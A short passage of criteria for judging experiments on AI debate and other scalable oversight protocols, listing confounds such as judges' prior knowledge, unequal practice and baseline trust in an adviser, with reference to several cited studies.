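- It beats simple trust in an adviser who is right as often as a real one would be. Recchia and colleagues' participants did not manage this.
- Judges receive a similar amount of argument under both protocols, or the experiment includes a control for the difference, such as the independent advisers in the disagreement-resolution study.
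- The researchers measured what judges knew beforehand. Bowman and colleagues' results looked like successful oversight until the reanalysis suggested that people had mostly combined their own knowledge with trust in the model.
- Judges had the same preparation for both protocols, unlike those of Michael and colleagues, who had months more practice with debate.
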